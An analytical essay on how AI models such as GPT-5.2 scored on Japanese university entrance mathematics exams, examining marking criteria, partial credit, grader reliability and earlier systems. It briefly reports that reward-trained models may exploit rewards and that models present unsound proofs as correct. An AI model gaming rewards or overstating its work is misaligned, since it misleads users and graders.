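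Kimura found that mathematics exams at many other universities also got harder in 2026, and that these outnumbered the ones that got easier. Kyoto's science paper was among those that got harder. He singles out its problem 3, which asked for a proof about the largest integer satisfying a divisibility condition on the coefficients of a polynomial. Expanding the polynomial doesn't help much. The coefficient of x gives an upper limit on the integer, and a proof by induction, which carries a result from each whole number to the next, shows that the limit is reached. GPT-5.2 got full marks on the Kyoto paper as well.

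### What score was good enough?

The university sets no pass mark for mathematics because only the total score across subjects counts. But Academic Jobs reports a predicted "pass line" of about 60 points out of 120, mostly from partial credit, and suggests that 80 or more would be ideal for Natural Sciences III.

A figure of 60 looks plausible given the 2025 results. The lowest successful total in Natural Sciences I that year was 321 out of 550. An applicant with a typical Common Test score would have had about 98 points from it after scaling, and so needed roughly 223 of the 440 points on the written papers. That is 51%, which would be about 61 points in mathematics. Applicants who were strong in English or science could have passed with a lower mathematics score.

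If each problem was worth 20 points, two complete solutions and 5 points on each of the other four would make 60. Academic Jobs quotes similar estimates from social media. Some people considered two complete solutions safe for Natural Sciences I and II, and three for Natural Sciences III. Many said they had scored only 20 or 30 points. These were guesses by onlookers or people who had just left the exam, so they can't replace an actual average. But the low scores don't contradict a pass line of 60, because most applicants in every science track fail.

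The later Academic Jobs article cites the admission results as further evidence, saying that the minimum score for Natural Sciences I fell by 9.76 points to 303.39. Those figures can't both be right, because that track's minimum in 2025 was 321.00. They exactly fit Natural Sciences II, whose 2025 minimum was 313.15, so the site has probably mixed up the two tracks.

Even with that corrected, the fall is weak evidence about the difficulty of the mathematics paper. The same article reports that the minimum for Humanities I dropped by 11.3 points, yet Kimura saw no change in the difficulty of the humanities mathematics paper. Other subjects, or the Common Test, must have lowered scores too.

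## How did Kawaijuku's instructors grade the written proofs?

Applicants near the predicted pass line get most of their marks from unfinished answers, so markers have to decide how much partial credit to give. Markers in Japan usually split a model solution into steps, assign some of the problem's points to each, and give credit for the steps that appear in the answer. They also deduct points for smaller faults, such as a missing case, an unproven claim, or an argument that runs in only one direction.

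Some universities publish some of their marking criteria. Waseda, a private university in Tokyo, did so in *出題意図 及び 解答例* (2026), its notes on the mathematics exam that science and engineering applicants sat on 16 February. For most questions, Waseda gives only the final answer. For two proof questions about roots and whole numbers, its markers judge whether the applicant proved the statement correctly. For a question about a graph, they check the derivative, the account of where the function rises and falls, and the drawing. An applicant who drew the right curve by joining a few plotted points might therefore still lose marks. Waseda doesn't publish how many points each part is worth.

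In the next part of that problem, applicants must find a number that depends on a constant a. The answer is 0 when a < 1, 1 when a = 1, and 2 when a > 1. An applicant who forgot a = 1 would be wrong about only one value of a, but would miss one of the three cases.

### A right answer with half a proof

An example, not from the Tokyo exam, shows why markers read the whole argument. The problem is to find all numbers a for which x² + ax + 1 ≥ 0 for every x ≥ 0.

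Trying x = 1 gives 2 + a ≥ 0, so a ≥ −2. That is the right answer, but it is only half a proof. It shows that no number below −2 works. It doesn't show that −2 and everything above it do work, because the inequality has to hold for every x from 0 upwards and the solver has tried just one. For the other half, suppose a ≥ −2. Since x isn't negative, ax ≥ −2x, and therefore

x² + ax + 1 ≥ x² − 2x + 1 = (x − 1)² ≥ 0

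If a marker has 10 points to give, with 4 for the first half, 5 for the second and 1 for stating the conclusion, four different answers might score as follows.

| Answer | Fault | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Tries x = 1 and states a ≥ −2 | No proof that these values of a work | 5 |
| Tries x = 1, then proves the second half | None | 10 |
| Divides by x and uses x + 1/x ≥ 2 | Omits x = 0 | 9 |
| Requires a² − 4 ≤ 0 and states −2 ≤ a ≤ 2 | Omits a > 2 | 3 |

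The third solver divides by x to rewrite the condition as a ≥ −(x + 1/x). The right-hand side is at most −2 and equals −2 at x = 1, which settles both halves. But the division is invalid at x = 0, so the solver has to treat that case separately. The solver missed the last mark by leaving out a sentence saying that the expression equals 1 there, so the condition holds.

The fourth solver used the condition for a quadratic to be nonnegative for every real x, but the question concerns only x ≥ 0. With a = 3, the expression is negative only for some negative values of x, so 3 belongs in the answer. The attempt does correctly prove that the values from −2 to 2 work, and one marker might give 3 points for that and another 5.

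Different markers would also give the first answer different marks. One who cared more about the second half could make it worth 7 points and the first half 2, which would lower the answer's mark from 5 to 3. In *生成AI×定理証明支援系で変える数学証明問題の採点*, a student project on marking proofs by computer, Suzuki raises the concern that the same answer can get different marks when standards vary between schools and teachers.

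### Arguments that run in one direction

Teachers at Nara High School, a public school, found a one-way argument when they tested generative AI on mathematics problems. In *数学科での活用*, a report for a government programme on digital teaching, they describe asking for all the integer solutions of 2x + 3y = 1. They saw no contradiction in the AI's calculation, but it had treated two statements as equivalent when they weren't. Pointing this out didn't help. When the teachers supplied the definition of equivalence, the AI explained the definition but left the solution just as faulty.

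A full answer to their question has to go in both directions. One solution is x = 2, y = −1. Any other solution satisfies

2(x − 2) = −3(y + 1)

The right-hand side is a multiple of 3, so x − 2 must be one too. Every solution therefore has the form x = 2 + 3k and y = −1 − 2k for some integer k. To show that every pair of this form is a solution, the solver substitutes it back and gets 4 + 6k − 3 − 6k = 1, which holds for every k. A marker would expect to see this substitution or a chain of clearly reversible steps.

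Universities sometimes pay particular attention to one direction of an equivalence. Meiji University (2026), in its notes on a graduate entrance exam, says its markers check the proof that if a set of vectors is linearly dependent, one of them is a combination of the others. An answer that proved only the converse would miss this. Vectors are linearly dependent if they can be multiplied by numbers, not all zero, so that the results add up to zero. For example, if 2u + 3v − w = 0, then w = 2u + 3v. In the general proof, the applicant has to choose a vector whose number isn't zero, because the next step is to divide by that number.

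### How much detail is enough?

Even experienced instructors can't always tell how much proof a university wants. Kimura gives two examples from the 2026 exams. In the first, Asahikawa Medical University asked for all the points where a certain function isn't differentiable and added that applicants didn't need to prove differentiability. It didn't say that the answer alone would be enough, and Kimura expects that many applicants were unsure what to write.

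The other example comes from Kagoshima University, which asked for a proof that a number with a certain property exists. Kimura doubts that markers would accept "clear from the graph" and says he is curious about the marking criteria. For the equation cos x = x, for example, a sketch makes it obvious that the graphs of cos x and x cross somewhere between 0 and 1. A proof can use the function x − cos x, which is −1 at x = 0 and about 0.46 at x = 1. Since this function is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between. Even with a proof this short, markers could disagree about whether the applicant had to mention continuity.

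At Kyushu University, applicants had to find the curve where a tilted cylinder meets a coordinate plane. Kimura thinks most of them would have noticed that it was an ellipse, but that few outside the top group could derive its equation with a proper argument. Another Kyushu problem asked applicants to find an equation of degree four with a given irrational number as a solution, then show that no equation of degree two has that solution. He expects many correct answers to the first part, which needs only one example, but few precise answers to the second, which requires ruling out every possible quadratic.

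Markers also have to accept correct solutions that look nothing like their own. Aichi University of Education asked for a proof about the size of π. According to Kimura, Kawaijuku's model solution compares the circumference of a circle of radius 1 with the perimeters of a regular hexagon inside it and a square around it. The perimeters are 6 and 8, so 2π lies between them and π lies between 3 and 4. The question also let applicants use the fact that the circle has area π, and Kimura assumes that many of them compared areas instead. The hexagon's area is only about 2.60, and a regular octagon's is about 2.83, so neither shows that π is greater than 3. A regular twelve-sided figure inside the circle has an area of exactly 3, so an applicant who used it would have a complete proof with almost nothing in common with the model solution.

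### The instructors' comments on GPT-5.2's answers

Kawaijuku instructors who marked the answers in both 2025 and 2026 told *Nikkei* that the written arguments had improved significantly, according to The Asia Business Daily. On the science mathematics paper, they praised GPT-5.2's "extremely sophisticated reasoning process" and considered its answers far closer to model solutions than those of 2025, when OpenAI's model lost marks for poor explanations.

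These comments were translated from Japanese for a Korean newspaper's summary and then into English, so the exact adjectives shouldn't carry much weight. They are still clear enough to show that the instructors judged the arguments and thought they were good, which six correct final answers alone wouldn't show.

Being close to a model solution is harder to interpret. It may mean that GPT-5.2 used the same methods as Kawaijuku's own sample answers, or that its proofs were as complete and orderly as a model answer. Only the second would be a compliment, because a valid proof can use a different method, as the π question shows, and a proof that uses the usual method can still contain a mistake. The instructors gave full marks, though, so they presumably found no mistake worth a point.

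Markers may reward clear writing as well as correct reasoning. According to Waseda's notes on its 2026 master's exam in mathematics, markers assess accurate knowledge, consistent and accurate reasoning, and an explanation that a reader can easily follow. Language models are good at writing such explanations, and a fluent explanation can make a weak step easier to overlook. Praise for the writing is therefore weaker evidence of correct reasoning than the full marks are.

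The reports by The Asia Business Daily, Kyodo News, Asia News Network and Japan Forward name no markers and contain no comments on individual problems, not even problem 6, the hardest of the six. Kimura teaches mathematics at Kawaijuku, but none of these reports connects him with the marking.

### How far can the grading be trusted?

It is unclear from the news coverage who wrote Kawaijuku's marking criteria or how detailed they were. Toshin, by contrast, says its own staff wrote the model answers and marking criteria for its test. The Asia Business Daily describes the work as a joint study with LifePrompt and Kawaijuku, so Kawaijuku had some part in the project whose results it marked.

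The instructors almost certainly knew that they were marking an AI's work, since those who had taken part in both years compared the new answers with the previous year's. Instructors who expected a strong performance might have read unclear steps generously, while those suspicious of AI might have looked harder for errors. LifePrompt could have reduced this problem by mixing the model's answers with those of good students, all typed in the same format, and not telling the markers which were which, but there is no report that it did.

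There is some evidence against general leniency. OpenAI's model got only 38 points in mathematics in 2025, and at least some of the instructors marked in both years. GPT-5.2 also got a very low mark in world history in 2026. Different instructors probably marked history and mathematics, so the history mark is weak evidence about the mathematics markers in particular, but it suggests that Kawaijuku hadn't set out to give the AI a flattering result.

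None of the reports gives the number of people who marked each answer. A second marker helps most when an answer has a gap that is easy to miss. If each marker had an 80% chance of noticing such a gap, one marker would miss it 20% of the time, and two working independently would both miss it 4% of the time. The benefit would be smaller if they tended to make the same mistakes, for instance by overlooking a step that was also missing from the model solution they both used.

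Even perfect agreement between Kawaijuku's markers wouldn't show that the university would agree with them. Rui Yoshida, an associate professor at the University of Tokyo, distinguishes reliability from validity in *学習評価* (2026), a set of slides on assessment and generative AI. Reliability is how stable and consistent the results are, and validity is whether an assessment measures what it is supposed to measure. Two instructors who both accepted "clear from the graph" would be consistent, but they wouldn't be measuring what a stricter examiner wanted. Kawaijuku could test its marking by having students from earlier years rewrite their exam answers from memory, then comparing its instructors' marks with the official ones.

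### Why full marks are easier to trust

Markers have much less room to disagree about a complete answer than a partial one. The points for the steps of a solution add up to the problem's maximum, so an answer with every step gets full marks however the marker divides the points. In the example above, both markers give the complete proof 10 points, but one gives the half proof 5 and the other gives it 3. Similarly, someone who solves all six problems gets 120 however the points are divided among them, whereas a score of 38 depends heavily on what the markers thought each fragment was worth.

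Markers can still differ in how strictly they judge each step. Any error in a perfect score must be an overestimate, since the maximum is 120. If a stricter marker took 2 points off every answer, GPT-5.2 would have 108. It would lose its lead over the best human applicant only if its score were about 50 points too high, and people who prepare students for this exam are very unlikely to make an error that large. They are much more likely to have missed a mistake worth a point or two, which would be enough to make the score less than perfect.

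The most likely place to lose such a point is a question that required a drawing. When Toshin gave the Tokyo exam to three AI models, Claude worked out the equations for a figure but couldn't draw it, according to Nagase. All three models got full marks on the humanities mathematics paper in that test, so the question was probably on the science paper. In LifePrompt's test, GPT-5.2 may have produced an image or described the figure in words. A description can be mathematically complete. For example, x² + y² ≤ 1 and y > 0 specify the upper half of a disc, without its straight edge. But the university told applicants to draw, and it might take off points for an answer with no drawing, however exact the description. The reports don't explain how Kawaijuku's instructors handled this.

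Publishing the six answers would let other mathematicians check the marks. In the First Proof challenge, mathematicians set AI systems problems that needed some originality, and Scientific American reports that people eagerly analysed the purported proofs on discussion boards and social media. School-level proofs would be far easier to check, and a good mathematics teacher could do it in an afternoon.

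Suzuki's student project suggests another check, which combines generative AI with a proof assistant, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. If someone translated GPT-5.2's answers faithfully into that language, a proof assistant could settle whether the mathematics was correct. The translator would have to avoid filling in missing steps, since that could hide gaps a marker should penalise. The program also couldn't determine whether the original explanation was full enough for a University of Tokyo examiner.

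## Why did the score rise from 38 to 120 in one year?

The two scores come from different models taking different exams. According to Kyodo News, o1 scored 38 in 2025. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 120 on the 2026 exam, which Kimura judged harder, so an easier exam doesn't explain the rise. But the extra difficulty may have mattered less to a model than to students, because much of it came from time pressure.

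Giving o1 the 2026 paper would make a cleaner comparison. It would be less useful to test GPT-5.2 on the 2025 paper, because the model's training data may have included the solutions, which had been online for months before its release. There is no report that LifePrompt tried either.

### The Todai Robot's 80 points

Nine years before o1 scored 38, a very different AI system scored 80 out of 120 on a mock version of the same exam. It came from the Todai Robot project, named after the usual short name for the University of Tokyo, which Noriko Arai launched in April 2011 at the National Institute of Informatics (NII), a public research institute in Tokyo. According to Fujitsu, whose laboratories worked on the mathematics, the project aimed for a high score on the national multiple-choice test by fiscal 2016 and a score good enough for admission to the University of Tokyo by fiscal 2021.

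Yoyogi Seminar, a preparatory school, set the 2016 mock exam, and 1,168 students took the science mathematics paper. NII's press release *センター試験模試 6 科目で偏差値 50 以上* (2016) gives the marks for each problem, out of 20.

| Problem | Topic | Todai Robot | Student average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Binomial theorem, integers | 20 | 10.2 |
| 2 | Probability and recurrence relations | blank | 9.9 |
| 3 | Plane coordinates, largest value | 20 | 4.7 |
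| 4 | Volume of a solid | 20 | 2.4 |
| 5 | Limits and definite integrals | blank | 0.3 |
| 6 | Complex plane | 20 | 3.3 |
| Total | | 80 | 30.8 |

The robot scored 2.6 standard deviations above the students' average. It got full marks on the volume problem, which most students could not solve, but gave no answer to the probability problem, one of the two that students found easiest.

This odd profile came from how the system worked. One program translated the Japanese text into formal statements, and another solved them, mainly by quantifier elimination. A quantifier is a phrase such as "for every x" or "there is an x", and quantifier elimination replaces a statement containing one with an equivalent statement without one. *Using Machine Learning to Improve Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition* (2018) gives an example. Over the real numbers, "there is an x such that x² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent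 to b² − 4c ≥ 0.

The earlier marking example, which asked for which values of a the inequality x² + ax + 1 ≥ 0 holds for every x ≥ 0, is another problem of this kind. Quantifier elimination turns it into a ≥ −2 by a fixed procedure. Every step replaces a statement with an equivalent one, so the result is proved in both directions, whereas a student might prove only one. The procedure works for any statement about real numbers that uses only polynomial equations and inequalities. That includes a majority of the questions on the University of Tokyo's mathematics exam, according to *Experience with Heuristics, Benchmarks & Standards for Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition* (2016).

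Trigonometric functions aren't polynomials, so the robot had sometimes left questions about them blank. For the 2016 exam, the team found ways to convert the common types, as NII's *数学（東大２次模試）76.2、物理（入試センター試験模試）59.0 数学と物理の偏差値を大幅に向上！* (2016) explains. A standard trick is to write c for cos θ and s for sin θ, and add the condition c² + s² = 1. To find the largest value of cos θ + sin θ, the solver then finds every k for which some numbers c and s satisfy both c² + s² = 1 and c + s = k. This gives k² ≤ 2, so the largest value is √2. The trick wouldn't work on the expression sin(cos x − x) from the 2026 paper, where x appears both inside a cosine and on its own.

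Reading the questions was at least as hard as solving them. The formula y = x², for example, can name a curve or impose a condition on two numbers, depending on the words around it. NII's *東大２次模試の数学で偏差値 76.2を記録！* (2016) describes a dictionary that covered even the particles of ordinary Japanese, and a program that worked out how one sentence related to the next. In 2016 the robot worked through the science paper without human help, but people still had to correct the translation of two problems on the humanities paper. In world history it scored 16 out of 60. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019) says the project ended in 2016, partly because it was difficult to build a machine that could "grasp meaning in a broad spectrum".

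A mock exam and a real one aren't directly comparable, so the robot's 80 doesn't prove it was better at mathematics than o1. But language models had nearly the opposite strengths to the robot's. They could read almost any question and write a fluent answer, but the steps in that answer didn't necessarily follow from one another.

### A failure in 2024 and a pass in 2025

LifePrompt first gave the University of Tokyo's written exam to an OpenAI model, GPT-4, in 2024. GPT-4 wasn't a reasoning model. It failed to reach the minimum passing score, and Japan Forward reports that it didn't qualify for any faculty. Neither Kyodo News nor Japan Forward gives a mathematics score for that year. In 2025, o1 reached the minimum passing score for the first time.

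A LifePrompt official quoted by Asia News Network seems to contradict this, saying that ChatGPT hadn't come within range of passing "last year" but had taken "only two years" to get the top score. Those statements are consistent only if the failure was in 2024, as Kyodo News and Japan Forward report. It would also be odd for Endo to talk of University of Tokyo-calibre AI in October 2025 if his company's latest test had ended in failure. "Last year" is probably a mistake by the official or the translator.

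o1 passed with 38 in mathematics, which a model could do on either the Natural Sciences I or III track if it did well in English and science. If o1 had about 100 of the 110 scaled points from the Common Test, it needed 183 of the 320 points in the other written subjects (57%) to reach the University of Tokyo's 2025 minimum total for Natural Sciences I. For Natural Sciences III, it needed 231 (72%). Kyodo News doesn't specify the track.

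The Asia Business Daily says OpenAI's model lost marks in 2025 because of poor explanations. Old results from the Todai Robot give an idea of how many marks can depend on the explanation. In 2015 the robot took a mock exam by the preparatory school Sundai. NII reported that it scored 2 points out of 120 in science mathematics if only final results counted, and 20 if the working was assumed to get full marks. All of these points came from one problem, so the right answer was worth 2 points and the working 18. On a humanities problem that the robot also answered correctly, the split was 4 and 16.

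If Kawaijuku's instructors used a similar split, six correct answers with no usable working would have earned between 12 and 24 points. So o1 could have found most of the right answers in 2025 and still scored 38. It could also have solved two problems almost perfectly and made no progress on the other four. The rise to 120 would mainly reflect better explanations in the first case and much better mathematics in the second. The news reports don't give marks for each problem in 2025, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

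### Right answers without proofs

Multiple-choice scores rose much less between 2025 and 2026. IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan's university entrance exams* gives LifePrompt's Common Test results for the subjects that applicants to Humanities I usually take.

| Year | Common Test, Humanities I subjects | Science mathematics paper | Model in the written exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 66% | no figure | GPT-4 |
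| 2025 | 91% | 32% (38 of 120) | o1 |
| 2026 | 97% | 100% (120 of 120) | GPT-5.2 Thinking |

The Common Test percentages cover several subjects, and a score of 91% leaves little room for improvement, so the exact difference is not very meaningful. Still, in 2025 OpenAI's models scored close to the top of the multiple-choice exam but earned less than a third of the marks for written mathematics.

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) found the same gap that spring on a much harder exam. The researchers gave reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, starting within hours of the problems' release. Students qualify for the olympiad through other contests, including the AIME, on which the leading models already did about as well as the best human contestants. Unlike the AIME, the olympiad asks for complete proofs, each worth 7 points.

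Each model attempted every problem four times. The four judges had all been on their country's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stage of selection for it. Two of them marked each solution independently, using a scheme they had agreed in advance. o1-pro, a more expensive version of o1, averaged 1.2 points out of 42.

The models were mostly good at algebra and arithmetic. They lost more marks through steps that didn't follow, and some dismissed a crucial step as trivial. They also tended to assume that a pattern in small cases would always continue. But n² + n + 41, for example, is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39 and equals 41² at n = 40. A solver with this habit would lose marks on a question like problem 6 of the 2026 Tokyo paper.

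Human contestants usually know when they haven't solved a problem, but the models almost always presented their answers as correct, and their proofs could look convincing. When Petrov and colleagues had another OpenAI model, o3-mini, mark the same solutions, it gave o1-pro an average of 19.3 instead of 1.2.

OpenAI's newer models did better in the same study, with o3 averaging 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. Nearly all of their points came from the two easiest problems. Petrov and colleagues tested these models later, when the problems were already public and the marking was no longer fully anonymous, so the improvement may be a little exaggerated. It still suggests that OpenAI's models were getting better at proofs soon after o1. By 2026, models from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had earned full marks at the world's most prestigious mathematics contest, according to Japan Today's *AI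 catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*.

### What changed in the models?

The move to reasoning models probably helps explain why o1 passed where GPT-4 had failed. It can't explain the rise from 38 to 120 by itself, because o1 was already a reasoning model. GPT-5.2 Thinking must have reasoned better, for longer, or both.

OpenAI has disclosed little about how it improved the score, and its December 2025 announcement doesn't describe GPT-5.2's training. In the announcement, OpenAI argues that mathematical ability depends on following logic through many steps, keeping quantities consistent, and avoiding small errors that compound.

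A modest gain in reliability at each step could produce a small rise on the Common Test and a much larger one on the written paper. Suppose a written solution takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will get the whole solution right only 35% of the time. If it improves to 99% on each step, that rises to 90%. On a multiple-choice question that takes two steps, the same improvement raises the success rate from 81% to 98%. These numbers are only an illustration, because real models can go back and correct mistakes, and markers give partial credit.

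GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 40.3% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath with Python available, which is strong evidence that it could find answers to problems much harder than the exam's. The score is weaker evidence that it could write proofs, since FrontierMath checks only answers, as Petrov and colleagues point out. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a score for o1, so it doesn't show how much of the progress came after the 2025 test.

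The same announcement has a better example of a proof, although it comes from the more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro. Without giving it an outline or intermediate steps, researchers asked that model to settle an open question in statistics: when estimating the unknown spread of a bell curve with a known mean, does more data always reduce the expected error? GPT-5.2 Pro wrote a proof that it does, which the researchers and outside experts checked. So by December 2025 OpenAI had at least one model that could write a new research-level proof.

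Changes in training might explain why the written arguments improved so much. Petrov and colleagues attribute part of the weakness they found to reinforcement learning that rewards a final answer. Models trained this way learn to put the answer in a box so that a program can find it. On one olympiad problem, Alibaba's QwQ model correctly concluded that all even numbers satisfied the conditions, but put only 2 in the box.

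An alternative is to reward the steps as well. According to seminar slides from NII (2025), these process rewards give a model more frequent feedback and make its training more stable, but the model may learn to exploit the reward instead of reasoning well. In the problem about x² + ax + 1, a reward for the final answer would give full credit to a model that tried x = 1 and stated a ≥ −2. A good process reward would penalise it for leaving out the second half of the proof. Such training would be consistent with the improvement Kawaijuku's instructors saw, but OpenAI hasn't said whether it trained GPT-5.2 this way.

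The instructors' comments establish that the explanations got better. Nagase similarly notes from Toshin's 2026 test that AI models could now write out their reasoning accurately as well as reach the right answer. Neither observation shows why the explanations improved.

IntelliNews credits the better mathematics results on the Common Test to faster processing and better reading comprehension. Faster processing lets a model reason at length in less time, but it doesn't make a proof correct. Better reading is a more plausible explanation, since LifePrompt gave GPT-5.2 the questions as images. But Kyodo News doesn't explain how o1 received the questions in 2025, and Toshin found that models still struggled in 2026 with questions that required reading information from a figure. There is no evidence that o1 lost marks by misreading the mathematics problems.

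Some of the rise could also have come from a better prompt, access to code, or luck. If LifePrompt ran each paper only once, o1 might have had an unusually bad run and GPT-5.2 an unusually good one. Luck could easily account for the marks on one problem, but each problem is worth 20 points, so the 82-point rise equals the marks for more than four problems.

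## Did other tests of AI on this paper and similar exams agree?

Toshin tested GPT-5.2 on the same exam and published its results on 3 March 2026, eight weeks before LifePrompt. Like LifePrompt, Toshin found that AI models could pass comfortably, even in Natural Sciences III, and gave GPT-5.2 full marks in humanities mathematics. But Toshin ranked GPT-5.2 last of three models overall, and it is unclear whether its markers gave GPT-5.2 full marks in science mathematics.

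### Toshin's exam-day test

Toshin gave the exam to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 25 and 26 February, as soon as the applicants had finished. Nagase says the timing mattered because questions and answers spread online after an exam and could affect the results. GPT-5.2 had come out in December and the other two models earlier in February, so the questions could not have been in their training data. Toshin left out the Chinese model DeepSeek, partly because its latest version dated from December and partly because it hadn't scored well in a 2025 trial.

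Toshin's staff converted the questions to text and supplied figures and tables as images. Where a question set no length limit, they calculated one from the answer sheet, allowing 30 characters a line, and told the models to keep to it. Nagase says the models had no "prior learning". This presumably means that Toshin gave them no practice questions or sample answers first, since every language model learns from a great deal of text before its release.

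Toshin's teaching department wrote the model answers, point allocations and marking criteria on the day of the exam, and the markers gave partial credit. All three models scored at least 80% in both the humanities and the sciences, and Claude scored highest, at close to 90%. Academic Jobs' *AI Breakthrough* puts Claude's score at about 89% but gives no source.

The models needed one or two minutes for Japanese history or world history, and less than 20 minutes for mathematics. Nagase doesn't specify whether the mathematics paper was the humanities or the science version. On the science paper, 20 minutes would be a little over three minutes per problem.

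Most of the weaknesses Toshin found were in reading figures and historical sources. On Japanese history questions, the models tended to summarise the documents provided instead of restating their content in the historical terms examiners look for.

Like LifePrompt, Nagase has a commercial interest in the subject. Much of its announcement promotes its AI-based courses, and it plans to use the findings to develop more of them.

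### Did GPT-5.2 get 120 in Toshin's test?

The text of Nagase's announcement gives no science mathematics score for any of the three models, though a headline reports that all three got perfect scores in humanities mathematics. Three perfect scores on the harder science paper would have been bigger news, so at least one model probably lost marks there. Claude is the obvious candidate, because it failed to produce a drawing that one question required.

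The overall percentages don't show what GPT-5.2 scored in mathematics. Toshin tested only the second-stage exam, so 80% should mean at least 352 of 440 points. With 120 in mathematics, GPT-5.2 could have reached that with 232 of the other 320 points, or 72.5%. But it probably earned 277 points in the other subjects in LifePrompt's test. If Toshin's markers had given it the same 277, its mathematics score would have been at least 75, to reach 352, and at most 118, because its total was lower than Claude's, which was below 90%.

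Toshin's results confirm part of LifePrompt's. The humanities paper included all of problem 2 from the science paper and the first two parts of problem 4. A second group of markers, using their own criteria, therefore gave GPT-5.2 full marks on one of the six science problems and on much of another. Kimura had recommended both problems to applicants, so these results provide little evidence of how GPT-5.2 did on problem 6.

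If GPT-5.2 did fall short of 120, it may have left out the drawing, as Claude did, or misread a figure. Or Toshin's markers may have been stricter about a step that Kawaijuku's accepted. Nagase lists the model only as "GPT-5.2" and doesn't say whether it was the Thinking version or how much reasoning effort Toshin allowed it. A model that reasoned for less time would be more likely to make mistakes on a paper this hard.

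### The question that required a drawing

The question told applicants to draw their answer on a plane, but Claude gave only the formulas. Nagase doesn't give the question's number or report how the other two models did on it. Problems 3 and 5 both dealt with sets of points in a plane, so the question was probably part of one of them.

A simpler question shows what is left to do once the formulas are right. There is one line y = 2tx − t² for each number t from 0 to 1, and the task is to draw every point that lies on at least one of these lines. For a fixed x, the solver needs the lowest and highest values of y as t varies. Completing the square gives

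2tx − t² = x² − (t − x)²

The highest value is therefore x² when x is between 0 and 1, since t can then equal x. Otherwise, it occurs at t = 0 or t = 1. The lowest value always occurs at one of these endpoints.

| Values of x | Lowest y | Highest y |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 2x − 1 | 0 |
| From 0 to 1 | the smaller of 0 and 2x − 1 | x² |
| Above 1 | 0 | 2x − 1 |

The table describes the region completely. To draw it, a student has to notice that the parabola y = x² touches the line y = 0 at x = 0 and the line y = 2x − 1 at x = 1. The region includes a sliver above both lines but below the parabola, which a student who shaded only the area between the two lines would miss.

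A language model writes text, so it can produce the table much more easily than the picture. It could plot the region with a short program, if the testers let it run the program and counted the plot as part of the answer. Nagase doesn't mention whether Claude had this option. Claude's failure may therefore be due to the way Toshin set up the test, and it doesn't show that Claude misunderstood the geometry.

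The missing drawing probably lowered the score by only a few points. If it was worth 3 of the problem's 20 points, for example, an otherwise perfect paper would score 117.

Toshin's models also had trouble reading figures, which is a different skill from drawing them. A formula can specify a curve exactly, but a model given only a picture has to estimate where the curve crosses an axis or which of two lines is steeper.

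### Why did GPT-5.2 come first in one test and last in the other?

LifePrompt and Toshin tested different models from Google and Anthropic, and they also differed in how they entered and marked the questions.

| | LifePrompt | Toshin |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2, version not specified |
| Google model | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Anthropic model | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
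| Questions | Images | Text, with figures as images |
| Markers | Kawaijuku's instructors | Toshin's teaching staff |
| Exams in the total | Common Test and second stage | Second stage only |
| Science ranking | GPT-5.2 first, Gemini second | Claude, Gemini, GPT-5.2 |

The simplest explanation is that Google and Anthropic had newer, better models than the ones LifePrompt used, while OpenAI's entry was still GPT-5.2. Claude's position changed the most. The Asia Business Daily reports only that Claude Opus 4.5 passed. If Claude Opus 4.6 scored nearly 90% in science with Toshin and had a Common Test score like GPT-5.2's, its total would have been around 500.

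New models can't explain all of the disagreement, because GPT-5.2's own results also differed between LifePrompt's and Toshin's tests. In science, by the earlier estimate, it earned 397 of the 440 second-stage points in LifePrompt's test, or just over 90%, but it must have scored below 90% in Toshin's. In the humanities, it did better in Toshin's test, scoring at least 80%. LifePrompt's humanities total of 452 included about 107 points from the Common Test, which leaves around 345 for the written papers, or 78%.

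So Toshin's markers weren't simply stricter than Kawaijuku's. Length limits may explain some of the difference in the humanities. GPT-5.2 lost marks for overlong answers in LifePrompt's test, and Toshin calculated limits for the models where the questions gave none.

The format of the questions could have raised or lowered the score. A model given text doesn't have to read small exponents from an image, but someone has to transcribe the formulas correctly. If x² becomes x2, the meaning is ambiguous. GPT-5.2 got full marks in humanities mathematics whether the questions were given as text or as images, so neither format seems to have caused it serious trouble there.

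The two tests also agree more than the rankings suggest. In both, Gemini beat GPT-5.2 in the humanities. In science, GPT-5.2 led Gemini by only 7 points out of 550 in LifePrompt's test, a gap that a single physics or Japanese question could account for.

Neither LifePrompt nor Toshin reports having repeated its test, which would show how stable these rankings are. *User-Grounded Fidelity Probes*, by Manabu Higashida of Osaka University, describes how repetition changed a ranking in programming, a different kind of task from an entrance exam. Higashida had models write working code with more and more levels of nesting. When each model had one try, the results seemed to follow the models' supposed levels of ability. When he ran the task five times, the differences between three Claude models of the same generation disappeared.

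### Kyoto University's mathematics papers

GPT-5.2's full marks on both of Kyoto University's mathematics papers came from the same company and preparatory school as its 120 at Tokyo, so they can't be used to check whether Kawaijuku's instructors were too generous. They do make luck a less convincing explanation. A model that was 90% reliable on each problem, as in the earlier example, would have about a 53% chance of a perfect score on one paper, but only about an 8% chance of perfect scores on all four Tokyo and Kyoto papers. This calculation is rough, because the Tokyo papers shared some problems and humanities papers tend to be easier, but it suggests that GPT-5.2 was well above 90% reliable on problems of this kind.

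Kyodo News reported that the top successful applicants at Kyoto scored 734 in the Faculty of Law and 1,098 in the Faculty of Medicine. GPT-5.2 scored 37 and 78 points higher, respectively.

### The Korean entrance test

South Korea's College Scholastic Ability Test, a national exam held each November, plays much the same role as Japan's Common Test. In November 2026 a reporter at *The Korea Times* gave the new mathematics questions to three AI products and compared their answers with the official key (Jung, 2026, *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*). The 46 questions came from a common section and three electives, though each student takes only one elective.

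| Product | Right | Wrong | Not answered or not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (paid) | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Perplexity (free) | 44 | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGPT (free) | 32 | 2 | 12 |

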